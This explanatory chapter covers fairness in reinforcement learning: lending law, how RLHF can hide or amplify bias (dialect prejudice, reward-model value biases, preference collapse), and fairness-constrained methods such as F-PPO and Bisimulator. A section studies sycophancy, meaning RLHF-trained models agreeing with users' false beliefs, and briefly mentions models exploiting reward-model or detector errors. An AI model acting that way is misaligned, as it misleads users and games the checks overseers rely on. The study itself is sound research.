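Lee and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning may be more problematic under discrimination law than supervised learning, because it explores and so can treat two similar applicants differently by chance. A policy that becomes fairer for a group may still produce unfair decisions about individuals while it learns, and the lender could be liable for them. Learning can also be slow. In simulations by Niki Kilbertus and colleagues (2020), lenders that explored at random took about 50 steps to overtake those that did not.

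Kilbertus and colleagues also proposed a compromise, in which the lender approves everyone who looks profitable and randomises only among the rest. Unless the lender's budget is fixed, this doesn't deny a loan to anyone who would ordinarily get one. But two people with the same doubtful record can still get different decisions.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race and sex, and requires them to give reasons when they refuse someone. It would be awkward for a lender to give a random draw as the reason. Since late 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has moved to stop treating unequal effects alone as a violation of the Act, which would make it harder to challenge an unintended disparity produced by an agent. Penalties for discrimination can still be large. City National Bank had to pay over $31 million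 in a case about lending to Black and Latino people, according to She and colleagues.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, whose duties take effect in stages, classifies software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. If such a system keeps learning in use, its developers must limit the risk of a feedback loop, in which biased outputs influence its later inputs. Testing a high-risk system on real people before its release generally requires their informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These rules don't settle how far a lender's agent may explore once it is on the market. Lee and colleagues conclude that the legal status of reinforcement learning in credit decisions remains unclear.

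## Does training on human feedback remove bias from language models or deepen it?

A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid. Most answers from a chatbot have no such outcome, so developers ask people which answers they prefer and turn those choices into a reward. This method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has three steps:

1. A person, the *rater*, reads a prompt and two answers to it, and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons.
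2. A *reward model*, usually itself a modified language model, learns to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer y a score r(y), and the chance that raters prefer y to y′ should equal 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))). If raters split 60–40 between two answers, the scores differ by about 0.41.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving away from the base model.

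In the third step, training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_base)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the base model's, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty discourages the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. If training works perfectly, the result is

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

where x is the prompt. The model's probability of giving an answer is its old probability times a factor that grows with the reward, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Here π_base is the model at the start of the third step, usually after some training on example answers. An answer with a base probability of zero stays at zero, which is an idealised version of the dispute over whether reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model.

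Bias can therefore come from the base model's text or from the reward, and β determines which of them matters more.

### What raters correct and what they miss

There is a reasonable case that human feedback reduces bias. Internet text over-represents some people and contains plenty of prejudice, and raters can mark down answers that repeat it. Liu (2023) argued in *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that feedback from a diverse range of raters could counter historical, representation and measurement bias more directly than existing methods.

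The formula supports this when raters agree. Suppose the base model gives a demeaning answer half the time and a respectful one the other half, and 95% of raters prefer the respectful one. With β at 1, the trained model gives the demeaning answer 5% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds against it are about six trillion to one (19¹⁰).

Real models have improved in this way when the prejudice is easy to see. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. The researchers first measured which adjectives each model associated with African Americans when the prompt named the group. Then they left race out and asked the models to predict what a speaker was like from statements in African American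 English or standard American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the same sentence with "I am". The numbers below are average ratings of the top adjectives, from −2 for very negative to 2 for very positive.

| | GPT-3, without feedback | GPT-3.5, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | −0.22 (aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy) | 1.05 (brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic) |
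| Prompt contains only the dialect | −1.15 (dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy) | −1.03 (lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious) |

The overt stereotypes became much more favourable, while the small change in the covert ones was not statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the people who filter training data and rate answers recognise open racism but seldom notice prejudice against a dialect. They conclude that feedback can widen the gap between a model's statements about a group and its judgements of that group's members. In this comparison the gap more than doubled, from 0.93 to 2.08, but only because the overt statements improved, so feedback concealed the prejudice without making it clearly worse.

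Such concealment can still cause harm if a developer tests only prompts that name a group. Hofmann and colleagues also gave models hypothetical trials in which a short text by the defendant was the only evidence. The models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the crime was first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Most of these models had no training on human feedback, so the figures show the prejudice that feedback would need to correct.

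### Dialect in the reward models

A reward model could pass the prejudice on, or add to it, by giving low scores to answers in the dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models, including some that supply a reward indirectly through their probabilities. They used software to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, into African American English. A good reward model should still score the better answer higher. Every model did so less often after translation, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

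In one case, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model scored the refusal higher in standard English, but in the translated version it gave the higher score to an answer that included the PIN. This error is a failure of safety as well as fairness, because it would train a language model to disclose private information in one dialect that it would withhold in another.

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of matching texts. All 17 reward models scored the standard English version higher than its machine translation into African American English. But when the texts came from speakers of African American English and people had translated them into standard English, only six models scored the standard version clearly higher. Nine scored the original higher, and two showed no clear difference. The machine translations may have scored lower simply because they sounded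 unnatural. The test on human writing also had a weakness, because reward models normally score responses to prompts and this test included no prompts.

A follow-up study, *The Dialect Tax* (2026), makes it look less likely that reward models penalise African American English uniformly. It found that eight of ten reward models scored African American English and standard English differently on average, but all ten changed their preference depending on the topic. One developer's reward model preferred standard English when built on a base version of Llama, but African American English when built on a version trained to follow instructions. Words found only in African American English scored higher than words found only in standard English, so the reward models were not simply penalising unfamiliar vocabulary. The current evidence therefore suggests that reward models treat dialect speakers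 erratically, which is hard to correct with a fixed bonus for dialect.

A user's stated identity and dialect can also have opposite effects on a finished model's behaviour. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two open models refused more requests when users said they were Black. The models refused almost no requests written in African American English, but those answers were less carefully sanitised.

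### Whose preferences the raters supply

Raters disagree on many questions because people in general disagree on them. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine language models' answers to 1,498 survey questions with those of Americans. For each question, it measured how far the probabilities a model gave the options were from a group's answers, and converted the distance to a score on which 1 is a perfect match. Suppose a question has four options, running from "a great deal" to "not at all". If half of a group picks the first option, half picks the second, and the model always picks the first, the score is 0.83.

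| Group | davinci, a base model | text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The model trained on human feedback matched each of these groups less well than the base model did. The decline was smallest for liberals and people with high incomes, so they became the better-matched groups. Telling the models to answer as a member of a particular group helped a little, but the disparities remained.

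The raters are an obvious possible cause. OpenAI's published account of an earlier model, InstructGPT, described raters who were mostly young and had degrees. Almost none were 65 or over, and people over 65 were among the groups that all nine models matched poorly. But Santurkar and colleagues warn that OpenAI may have used different raters for its commercial models. A feedback-trained model from AI21 Labs stayed close to that company's base models.

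A shift in opinions can't fully explain the lower scores either. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of its probability to a single answer, and no group of people is that uniform. It matched the most common views of liberals and moderates well, but not the range of views among them.

Some of the raters' choices may not express opinions at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people readily answer questions they have no view on, and often form a preference on the spot based on the wording. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. But the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so the choice of which raters to exclude also changes the values the reward model learns.

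Raters' working conditions might matter too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress or distressing material could change what raters prefer. If strain made each rater five percentage points more likely to choose a comforting answer, hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't average out the shift. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data yet.

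### Reward models that prefer "freedom" or "love"

Reward models trained on identical feedback can still give different rewards, because a reward model usually starts as a language model and keeps some of what that model learned from text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3.

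In an earlier study, several of the same researchers had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

To test whether this pattern was general, Christian and colleagues used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They scored words from a psychologists' dictionary of *agency* (individual goals, as in "success" and "freedom") and *communion* (relationships, as in "love" and "friends"). For the positive questions, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the negative questions. A Gemma reward model's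 top ten answers included, on average, five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama model. Llama's reward models also favoured words about authority and fairness, while Gemma's favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity.

The difference was already present before any reward model existed. Both the plain base models and the versions trained to follow instructions gave agency and communion words different probabilities in the same pattern. Christian and colleagues then compared the model families directly by rearranging the RLHF formula:

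r(x,y) = β log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) + a constant

This is the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2. It is weighted by how often the models give each answer, because otherwise tiny differences between absurd answers would dominate. Among all answers in the two models' shared vocabulary, "Freedom" scored highest for turning a small Gemma into a small Llama, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size.

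Finally, they trained their own reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. On a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed as the Llama model learned to reward words like "families" and the Gemma model words like "choice". It stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. They also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another source. The number of comparisons mattered more than their source, and it took roughly 100,000 to overcome most of the difference between Llama and Gemma.

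That figure does not apply to every reward model. One built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma one did, and 100,000 comparisons did not close its gap with either of the others. Two reward models from other developers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve part of the base model.

The study tested short answers and general values, so it doesn't show that any of these reward models treats men and women differently. It matters for inherited bias because the base model influences RLHF twice, through π_base and through the reward. Lowering β reduces the first influence but strengthens the second. A developer who changes only the raters may leave both influences in place.

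Reward models can also be biased towards a familiar writing style. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that when a language model and its reward model share a base model, the reward model may give inflated rewards to text in that base model's style. Training would then encourage the language model to keep its habits of phrasing, even if people would like other answers just as much.

### How a small majority becomes near-unanimity

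The optimisation step can exaggerate the leanings of both the base model and the raters. Suppose a question of opinion has two possible answers, and 60% of raters prefer answer A.

In the first case, the base model already gives A 80% of the time, and β is 1. The formula multiplies the two sets of preferences, giving 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for A and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for B. After rescaling, A's share is 0.48 / 0.56, or 86%, so the trained model favors A more than either the raters or the base model does.

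In the second case, the base model is evenly split, but β is 0.1. The formula now raises the raters' odds of 60 to 40 to the tenth power. The result is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A 98% of the time.

| Base model's share for A | Trained model, β = 1 | Trained model, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 94% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | 99.6% |

The base model's leaning largely remains under the larger penalty, but the raters' majority preference outweighs it under the smaller one. If the base model starts out producing A 80% of the time, no value of β can bring that down to the raters' 60%, because the reward favours A and training can only make A more common.

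In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this effect *preference collapse*, in which a model practically ignores minority preferences. They stress that it can happen even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. With no penalty, a 51% majority would be enough to make the model give one answer every time. Stopping training early reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

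When Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with two small models, the base model often assigned one answer a far higher probability than the other. Length may be part of the reason, because a model calculates an answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. If each word has a probability of about one half, ten extra words make an answer roughly 1,000 times less likely. These gaps are also hard to interpret because a model may almost never produce one particular sentence and still often express the same opinion in other words.

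*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, an 80–20 split among raters becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. The paper also shows the effect in creative writing. When asked for very short stories about a doctor and a relative, a model trained on preferences kept producing the same name, gender and family relationship. A small majority preference for one kind of doctor could turn into a stereotype, even if hardly any rater wanted every doctor to be alike.

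### Can training preserve disagreement?

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, so that training maximises the average of r − log π. Ideally, this gives π ∝ exp(r), which reproduces a 60–40 split regardless of the base model's probabilities. Because this would also allow meaningless text, they keep the usual penalty for answers that are very unlikely under the base model.

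They measured how far the trained models' preferences were from the reward model's. With their method, the distance fell from 2.23 to 1.57 (29%) for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 (41%) for OPT-1.3B. But in one set of runs on the Llama model, answers almost doubled in length and scored worse on a standard measure of how unpredictable text is. The method also matches the trained model's preferences to the reward model's rather than the raters', so any prejudice in the reward model remains.

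Slocum and colleagues keep both influences but let developers adjust them separately. Their formula is

π(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(β/α) · p(y)^(1/α)

where p is the share of raters who prefer the answer and α controls variety. Standard RLHF is the special case in which α equals β. Take the model that starts at 80% for A, with raters at 60% and β at 0.1. Standard training gives 99.6%, α = 0.2 gives 94%, and α = 1 gives 63%, close to the raters' split.

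In their experiments with a seven-billion-parameter model, this produced more varied text with less loss of quality than making each word more random. The experiments used *direct preference optimisation*, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model but has the same ideal solution as RLHF. Quality still fell when α was high, and the best results came from a setting between standard training and full proportionality.

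One reason is that disagreement is sometimes error. Raters in the data they used disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that was probably noise, so favouring the majority can remove mistakes, as a vote does. It can also reduce the effect of a prejudice that only a minority of raters hold. If 40% of raters prefer an answer that relies on a stereotype, a perfectly proportional model will give that answer 40% of the time, while standard training would almost eliminate it. Proportionality is a sensible aim for contested opinions but a poor one for factual questions or demeaning claims, and the formula treats them all the same way.

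Another proposal is to stop using scores. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) studied preferences that no reward model can represent. If three raters rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Scores matching these majorities would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

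*Nash learning* instead trains two models against each other, rewarding each for giving an answer that raters would prefer to the other's. In this example, the only stable outcome is for both models to give each answer a third of the time. Liu and colleagues proved that the method keeps more than one answer exactly when no answer beats all the others by majority vote. They also showed that such a winner becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows, under certain assumptions about how people rank them. But when there are only two answers and 60% of raters prefer A, Nash learning without a penalty gives A every time, so it doesn't protect the minority.

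Recruiting different raters is the most familiar remedy, and its value depends on what the raters are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three purposes. If raters only extend the designers' judgement, the pool doesn't need to be representative. If they provide evidence that the designers lack, diversity matters when it brings in that evidence. If they have authority to decide on behalf of the public, the pool should represent the public, as a randomly chosen legislature would.

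However, including a group among the raters doesn't guarantee that the model's answers will reflect its preferences. Suppose everyone in group B prefers one answer, everyone else prefers another, and the base model gives both equally often. With β at 0.1, raising group B's share of the raters from 2% to 10% changes almost nothing, because 9-to-1 odds raised to the tenth power still favour the majority's answer by billions to one. Raising the share from 40% to 60% increases how often the model gives group B's answer from about 2% to 98%. A more diverse pool of raters can therefore correct a mistaken majority, but reflecting a minority's preferences also requires changing the optimisation.

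### When raters reward agreement

Feedback can also teach a model to favour whatever the user already believes. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when RLHF increases it. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the belief. For any given prompt, the change in the rate of agreement is

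Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)]

where the covariance and the average are over the base model's answers. Sycophancy increases if this is positive on average across prompts with false beliefs. The expression is the Price equation from the discussion of hitchhiking traits, with exp(r/β) determining how much more common each answer becomes.

When optimisation is weak, meaning that β is large, the condition is simple. Agreement spreads if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Suppose they score 0.5 higher:

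| Agreement in the base model | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 98% |
| 1% | 3% | 60% |

Shapira and colleagues note that RLHF has little to amplify when the base model is confident of the facts. But the second row shows that strong optimisation can make even a rare answer common.

Strong optimisation can also reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, score 3. Corrections have the higher average, and with β at 1, training makes agreement less common. With β at 0.5, the charming answers get enough weight to make agreement more common, which a developer who checks only the average rewards would miss.

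Raters cause the problem when they favour agreement strongly enough, as measured by the average log-odds of their choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one. A simple majority of choices for agreement may not be enough, because a few comparisons in which raters firmly reject a falsehood can outweigh many in which they mildly prefer a pleasant answer. Suppose raters prefer agreement by 60–40 in nine out of ten comparisons, but prefer the correction by 99–1 in the tenth. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative, so an accurate reward model will favour correction on average.

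To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then generated several answers to each of these prompts and kept the one with the highest reward. Agreement became more common as the number of answers increased. On the remaining prompts, the same procedure made agreement less common. The same reward model can therefore make a language model more truthful on most questions and more sycophantic on a large minority.

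Raters may prefer answers that agree with a mistake in the prompt because agreement seems supportive, or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason is important, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Having someone else rate them might then be a fairly easy remedy, but it wouldn't remove a prejudice that most people share.

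Their own remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = r − λA, with λ = max(0, β log(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among correcting ones. In the example where agreeing answers score 0.5 higher, λ is 0.5, which cancels the advantage and leaves agreement at 30%. Shapira and colleagues proved that this penalty changes the result of ordinary RLHF less than any other way to stop agreement from increasing. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also derived a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs.

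They did not train a model with the correction, but they cite a 2024 study by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a program picked the best of several answers. Detecting agreement is difficult because a model can endorse a belief through its choice of emphasis without stating it. If the detector makes systematic errors, training may teach the model to exploit them. Someone must also decide which of the users' beliefs are false, which is harder for a claim about a social group than for a trivia question.

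The correction also aims only to keep agreement with users from rising above the base model's level. If the base model endorses a user's false claim about immigrants 30% of the time, the corrected training aims for no more than 30%. Lowering that rate would take a larger penalty or a base model less inclined to agree.

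## Can fairness be built into what the agent learns?

An agent that only maximises reward can treat groups less equally after training than before it. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) starts from the records of a policy that chose at random. On data about people's incomes, that policy earned almost the same average reward from the two genders, 0.498 and 0.501. Ordinary training raised the rewards to 0.902 and 0.737, but widened the gap from 0.003 to 0.165. Training on records from a more uneven policy, whose gap was already 0.114, ended with a similar gap of 0.172, so fairer records made little difference here.

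Researchers have tried to build fairness into training in three main ways. They subtract a penalty for unequal treatment from the reward, restrict the policies an agent may adopt, or change the rewards and information the agent receives.

### Penalties and constraints

A constraint turns the agent's task into this problem:

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to |B_A − B_B| ≤ ε

B_A and B_B are the long-run benefits that groups A and B receive under the policy, and ε is the largest gap the designers will accept. Designers have to decide what counts as a benefit. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes several choices, including the total reward from each group. Another is the *long-term benefit rate*, the total number of good payers a lender has approved divided by the total number of good payers who applied. This rate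 would have shown that the lender in the earlier example, who treated good payers equally in each round, did not treat them equally over both rounds.

A penalty is easier to add to an existing algorithm, but its effect depends on its weight. Suppose an agent can choose between three policies, and its score is profit minus the weight times the gap:

| Profit | Gap | Score, weight 20 | Score, weight 100 | Score, weight 500 |
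|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | **94** | 70 | −50 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 88 | **80** | 40 |
| 70 | 0.04 | 69 | 66 | **50** |

If the designers want a gap of at most 0.05, only the last policy qualifies, and the agent chooses it only when the weight exceeds about 333. Nobody knows that number before training, so *Lagrangian* methods adjust the weight during training, raising it while the gap is too large.

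*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard algorithm for training policies. PPO estimates each action's *advantage*, or how much more reward it brings than the policy usually gets from that state. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, while limiting how far the policy can move in one update. The penalty has one part for the gap in rewards so far and another for the gap in predicted future rewards. In a harvesting game where some players move more slowly, rewards were more equal with the penalty than with plain PPO. Slow and fast players both earned less, by similar proportions.

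Equality alone is an incomplete goal, since a lender that refuses everyone has no gap between groups. Reuel and Ma describe *welfare functions* that avoid this by scoring how well everyone does, with extra weight on whoever does worst. Suppose one policy gives two groups benefits of 2 and 8, and another gives them 4 and 5. The first has the larger total, but with a weight of 0.7 on the worse-off group and 0.3 on the other, the second scores higher, at 4.3 to 3.8. A policy that gives both groups nothing is equal but scores 0.

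### Being fair while still learning

Most of these methods judge the policy that training produces. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted the agent to be fair throughout its training too, because job applicants whom it mistreats while learning are still mistreated. Their rule applies in every state and every round, with high probability:

if Q\*(s, a) ≥ Q\*(s, a′), then P(a) ≥ P(a′)

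The agent may give one action a higher probability than another only if that action's true long-run value is higher, assuming good choices afterwards. A firm that gains equally from hiring in two populations must therefore target both equally.

An optimal policy can always satisfy this rule, so fairness doesn't reduce the reward of an agent that already knows everything about its environment. The rule causes difficulty while the agent is still learning, which Jabbari and colleagues proved using a chain of n states. In each state, going right moves the agent one state along, and going left sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5, except the last, which may give either 0.5 or 1.

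The agent has no data on whether right is better than left until it reaches the last state. If the reward there is 0.5, the two actions are equally good, and favouring right would break the rule. The agent therefore has to choose between them with equal probability at every step, and it reaches the last state only after choosing right n − 1 times in a row.

| States in the chain | Steps if the agent always goes right | Expected steps with a fair coin |
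|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1,022 |
| 20 | 19 | 1,048,574 |
| 30 | 29 | about 1.07 billion |

With k actions instead of two, the time grows roughly as kⁿ. Ordinary learning algorithms avoid this by exploring deliberately, for example with the upper-confidence-bound rule, but under this definition they cannot favour an action just because it is unfamiliar. A lender that gives an unfamiliar group extra loans to learn about it could also violate the definition.

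Jabbari and colleagues tried relaxing the rule in two ways. One, *approximate-choice fairness*, lets the agent choose a worse action slightly more often than a better one. With a margin of 0.1 in probability, the agent can go right 55% of the time, which cuts the expected time for 20 states to about 190,000 steps. The expected time still grows exponentially with the number of states.

*Approximate-action fairness* instead lets the agent favour one action over another unless the favoured action's long-run value is lower by more than some amount α. This helps much more, because when γ is 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of its size, so an agent far from the end of the chain can go right without risking a serious violation. The researchers' algorithm, Fair-E³, explores at random from each state until it can estimate the value of every action there. It then plans using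 only actions it estimates to be close to the best. Its learning time is polynomial in the number of states but exponential in 1/(1 − γ), and they proved that no algorithm can avoid this exponential dependence under their definition. With two actions, the exponential factor is about 1,000 when γ is 0.9 and about 10³⁰ when γ is 0.99, so the guarantee is of little practical use to an agent that plans far ahead.

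The rule is also weaker than it seems, because an agent can satisfy it by always picking group A when A is better and picking either group with equal probability when B is better. And since Q\* depends on the reward, following the rule does not correct a biased proxy reward, such as medical cost.

### Equal decisions now and equal groups later

*Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lear and Zhang, 2024) treats fairness as two separate requirements. *Short-term fairness* means equal treatment of recent applicants, which the law may require at every moment. *Long-term fairness* means that groups end up with the same distribution of qualifications, such as credit scores.

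They measure the long-term gap by the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest average change that would turn one group's scores into the other's. If every score in group A is two points higher than its counterpart in group B, the distance is 2. They prove that this distance limits how unequally a smooth decision rule can treat the groups. If one extra point never changes the chance of approval by more than 10 percentage points, a distance of 2 allows a gap in approval rates of at most 20 points, and a distance of 0.5 allows at most 5. The proof doesn't cover a lender with a sharp cut-off, where one point can turn a refusal into an approval.

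Their algorithm, F-PPO, handles the two requirements differently. In the lending version:

1. The policy gives a probability of approving the applicant and makes a decision.
2. The algorithm checks whether the opposite decision would reduce the gap in equal opportunity over the last 300 steps. If so, and if the policy was not too sure of its choice, the algorithm reverses the decision. Hu and colleagues call this *action massaging*.
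3. The loan changes the applicant group's credit scores, and the algorithm measures the Wasserstein distance again.
4. If the short-term gap is at most 0.05 and the distance has shrunk, the decision's advantage goes up. If the short-term gap is larger and the distance has grown, the advantage goes down. When the two kinds of fairness point in different directions, the advantage stays as it was.
5. PPO updates the policy as if the altered decisions had been its own.

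The limit on reversals is weaker than it sounds. It starts at zero and loosens during training, and under the paper's formula, the algorithm can eventually reverse a decision that the policy gave a 99% probability.

Hu and colleagues compared F-PPO with plain PPO, with a lender that enforces equal opportunity at every step, and with A-PPO, which penalises short-term unfairness through the advantage. All four earned similar rewards in the lending simulation. The three fairness methods kept the short-term gap below 0.1, while plain PPO's was much larger. But the difference between the groups' credit scores grew over time under A-PPO, while under F-PPO it was the smallest of the four and kept shrinking. In a second simulation, where the agent assigns inspectors to places with different incident rates, A-PPO again had the best short-term fairness and some of the worst long-term results. Without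 action massaging, F-PPO could no longer guarantee short-term fairness.

### Changing what the agent sees

Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, leave the learning algorithm alone and alter its rewards and observations. Two states are *bisimilar* if they give the same rewards and lead to equivalent futures. A *bisimulation metric* measures how far two states are from that:

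d(x, y) = |R(x) − R(y)| + γ · W(next states after x, next states after y)

R is the expected reward under the current policy, and W is the Wasserstein distance, which uses d itself to measure how far apart two future states are. Suppose a lender earns 10 cents more from one applicant than from another, in this round and every later one. If γ is 0.9, d is 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 cents. The difference in long-run value between two states can never exceed d, so shrinking d between groups also lowers the maximum gap in long-run return.

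Their method, Bisimulator, repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Match applicants by their rank within their own group, so that the top quarter of one group is compared with the top quarter of the other. Raw scores might hardly overlap.
3. Adjust a correction to the reward, which depends on group, until matched applicants bring similar rewards.
4. Adjust how credit scores appear to the agent, so that matched applicants also seem to have similar futures. Their real scores and chances of repaying stay the same.
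5. Train the policy with an ordinary algorithm on the altered rewards and scores.

In the lending simulation, the method learned to show the agent a larger rise in score when someone from the disadvantaged group repaid, and a smaller fall when they defaulted. The results, averaged over ten training runs, were:

| Agent | Return | Final gap in credit scores | Good payers approved, advantaged group | Good payers approved, disadvantaged group |
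|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,869 | 3.02 | 95% | 42% |
| Equal opportunity at every step | 3,794 | 2.71 | 83% | 73% |
| A-PPO | 3,366 | 2.31 | 87% | 84% |
| ELBERT-PO (long-term benefit rate) | 3,636 | 2.28 | 100% | 98% |
| PPO with Bisimulator | 3,583 | 2.24 | 100% | 100% |

Bisimulator's return was about 7% lower than PPO's, and it did about as well as ELBERT-PO. A version that changed only the reward did equally well, so altering the scores added little. The last two columns can make a careless lender look good, because a lender that approved everybody, including borrowers whom a default would hurt, would also score 100%.

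In a simulation of college admissions, applicants can pay to raise their test scores, and the disadvantaged group has less money to do so. Plain PPO, which learns from reward, produced a worse disparity than a supervised classifier. It admitted only 22% of the disadvantaged applicants who would have succeeded, while the classifier admitted 53%. Bisimulator removed the disparity by changing the reward, and admitted 100% of these applicants with almost no loss of return.

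### Does fairness have to cost so much?

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, study the conflict between fairness and profit in lending. They require the groups' average scores after the loans to differ by no more than a set amount, and define the *price of fairness* as the largest share of profit a lender could lose by complying.

In a single round, requiring equal group averages can provably cost a lender close to 100% of its profit, even when the groups are almost identical. Suppose two groups have the same average score, the only profitable borrowers are 1% of group A, and nobody in group B would benefit from a loan. Lending to the 1% would raise group A's average, so a lender that must keep the averages exactly equal earns nothing.

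The lender can recover early losses over many rounds, as in the earlier example of applicants just below the cut-off. Jabbari and Wang's investment policy lends to everyone whose score is likely to rise. As these borrowers' scores approach the maximum, the gap shrinks and the loans become profitable. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, this policy reduced the gap and earned more than a lender that maximised each round's profit.

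The proofs rely on strong assumptions. In one version, borrowers almost never default, and those with the top score never do. In another, the lender observes several outcomes for each person before changing their score. Both versions leave out people whom a loan would probably harm, so a gap among them can remain. The lender must also be able to withstand the early losses.

Historical disadvantage can make it impossible to satisfy several fairness measures at once, so Hu and colleagues enforce only one short-term measure. Somebody has to choose which measure to violate until the conflict eases, which they expect to happen as the groups' qualifications converge. Their result about the Wasserstein distance supports this expectation for smooth rules.

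### Unknown groups and incomplete records

F-PPO and Bisimulator both require each person's group membership, and their policies can use it when making decisions. A lender often lacks this information or isn't allowed to use it. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues note that earlier research found that deleting it does little to prevent discrimination. A designer could use group membership to calculate a penalty during training without giving the finished policy access to it, but would still have to collect the data.

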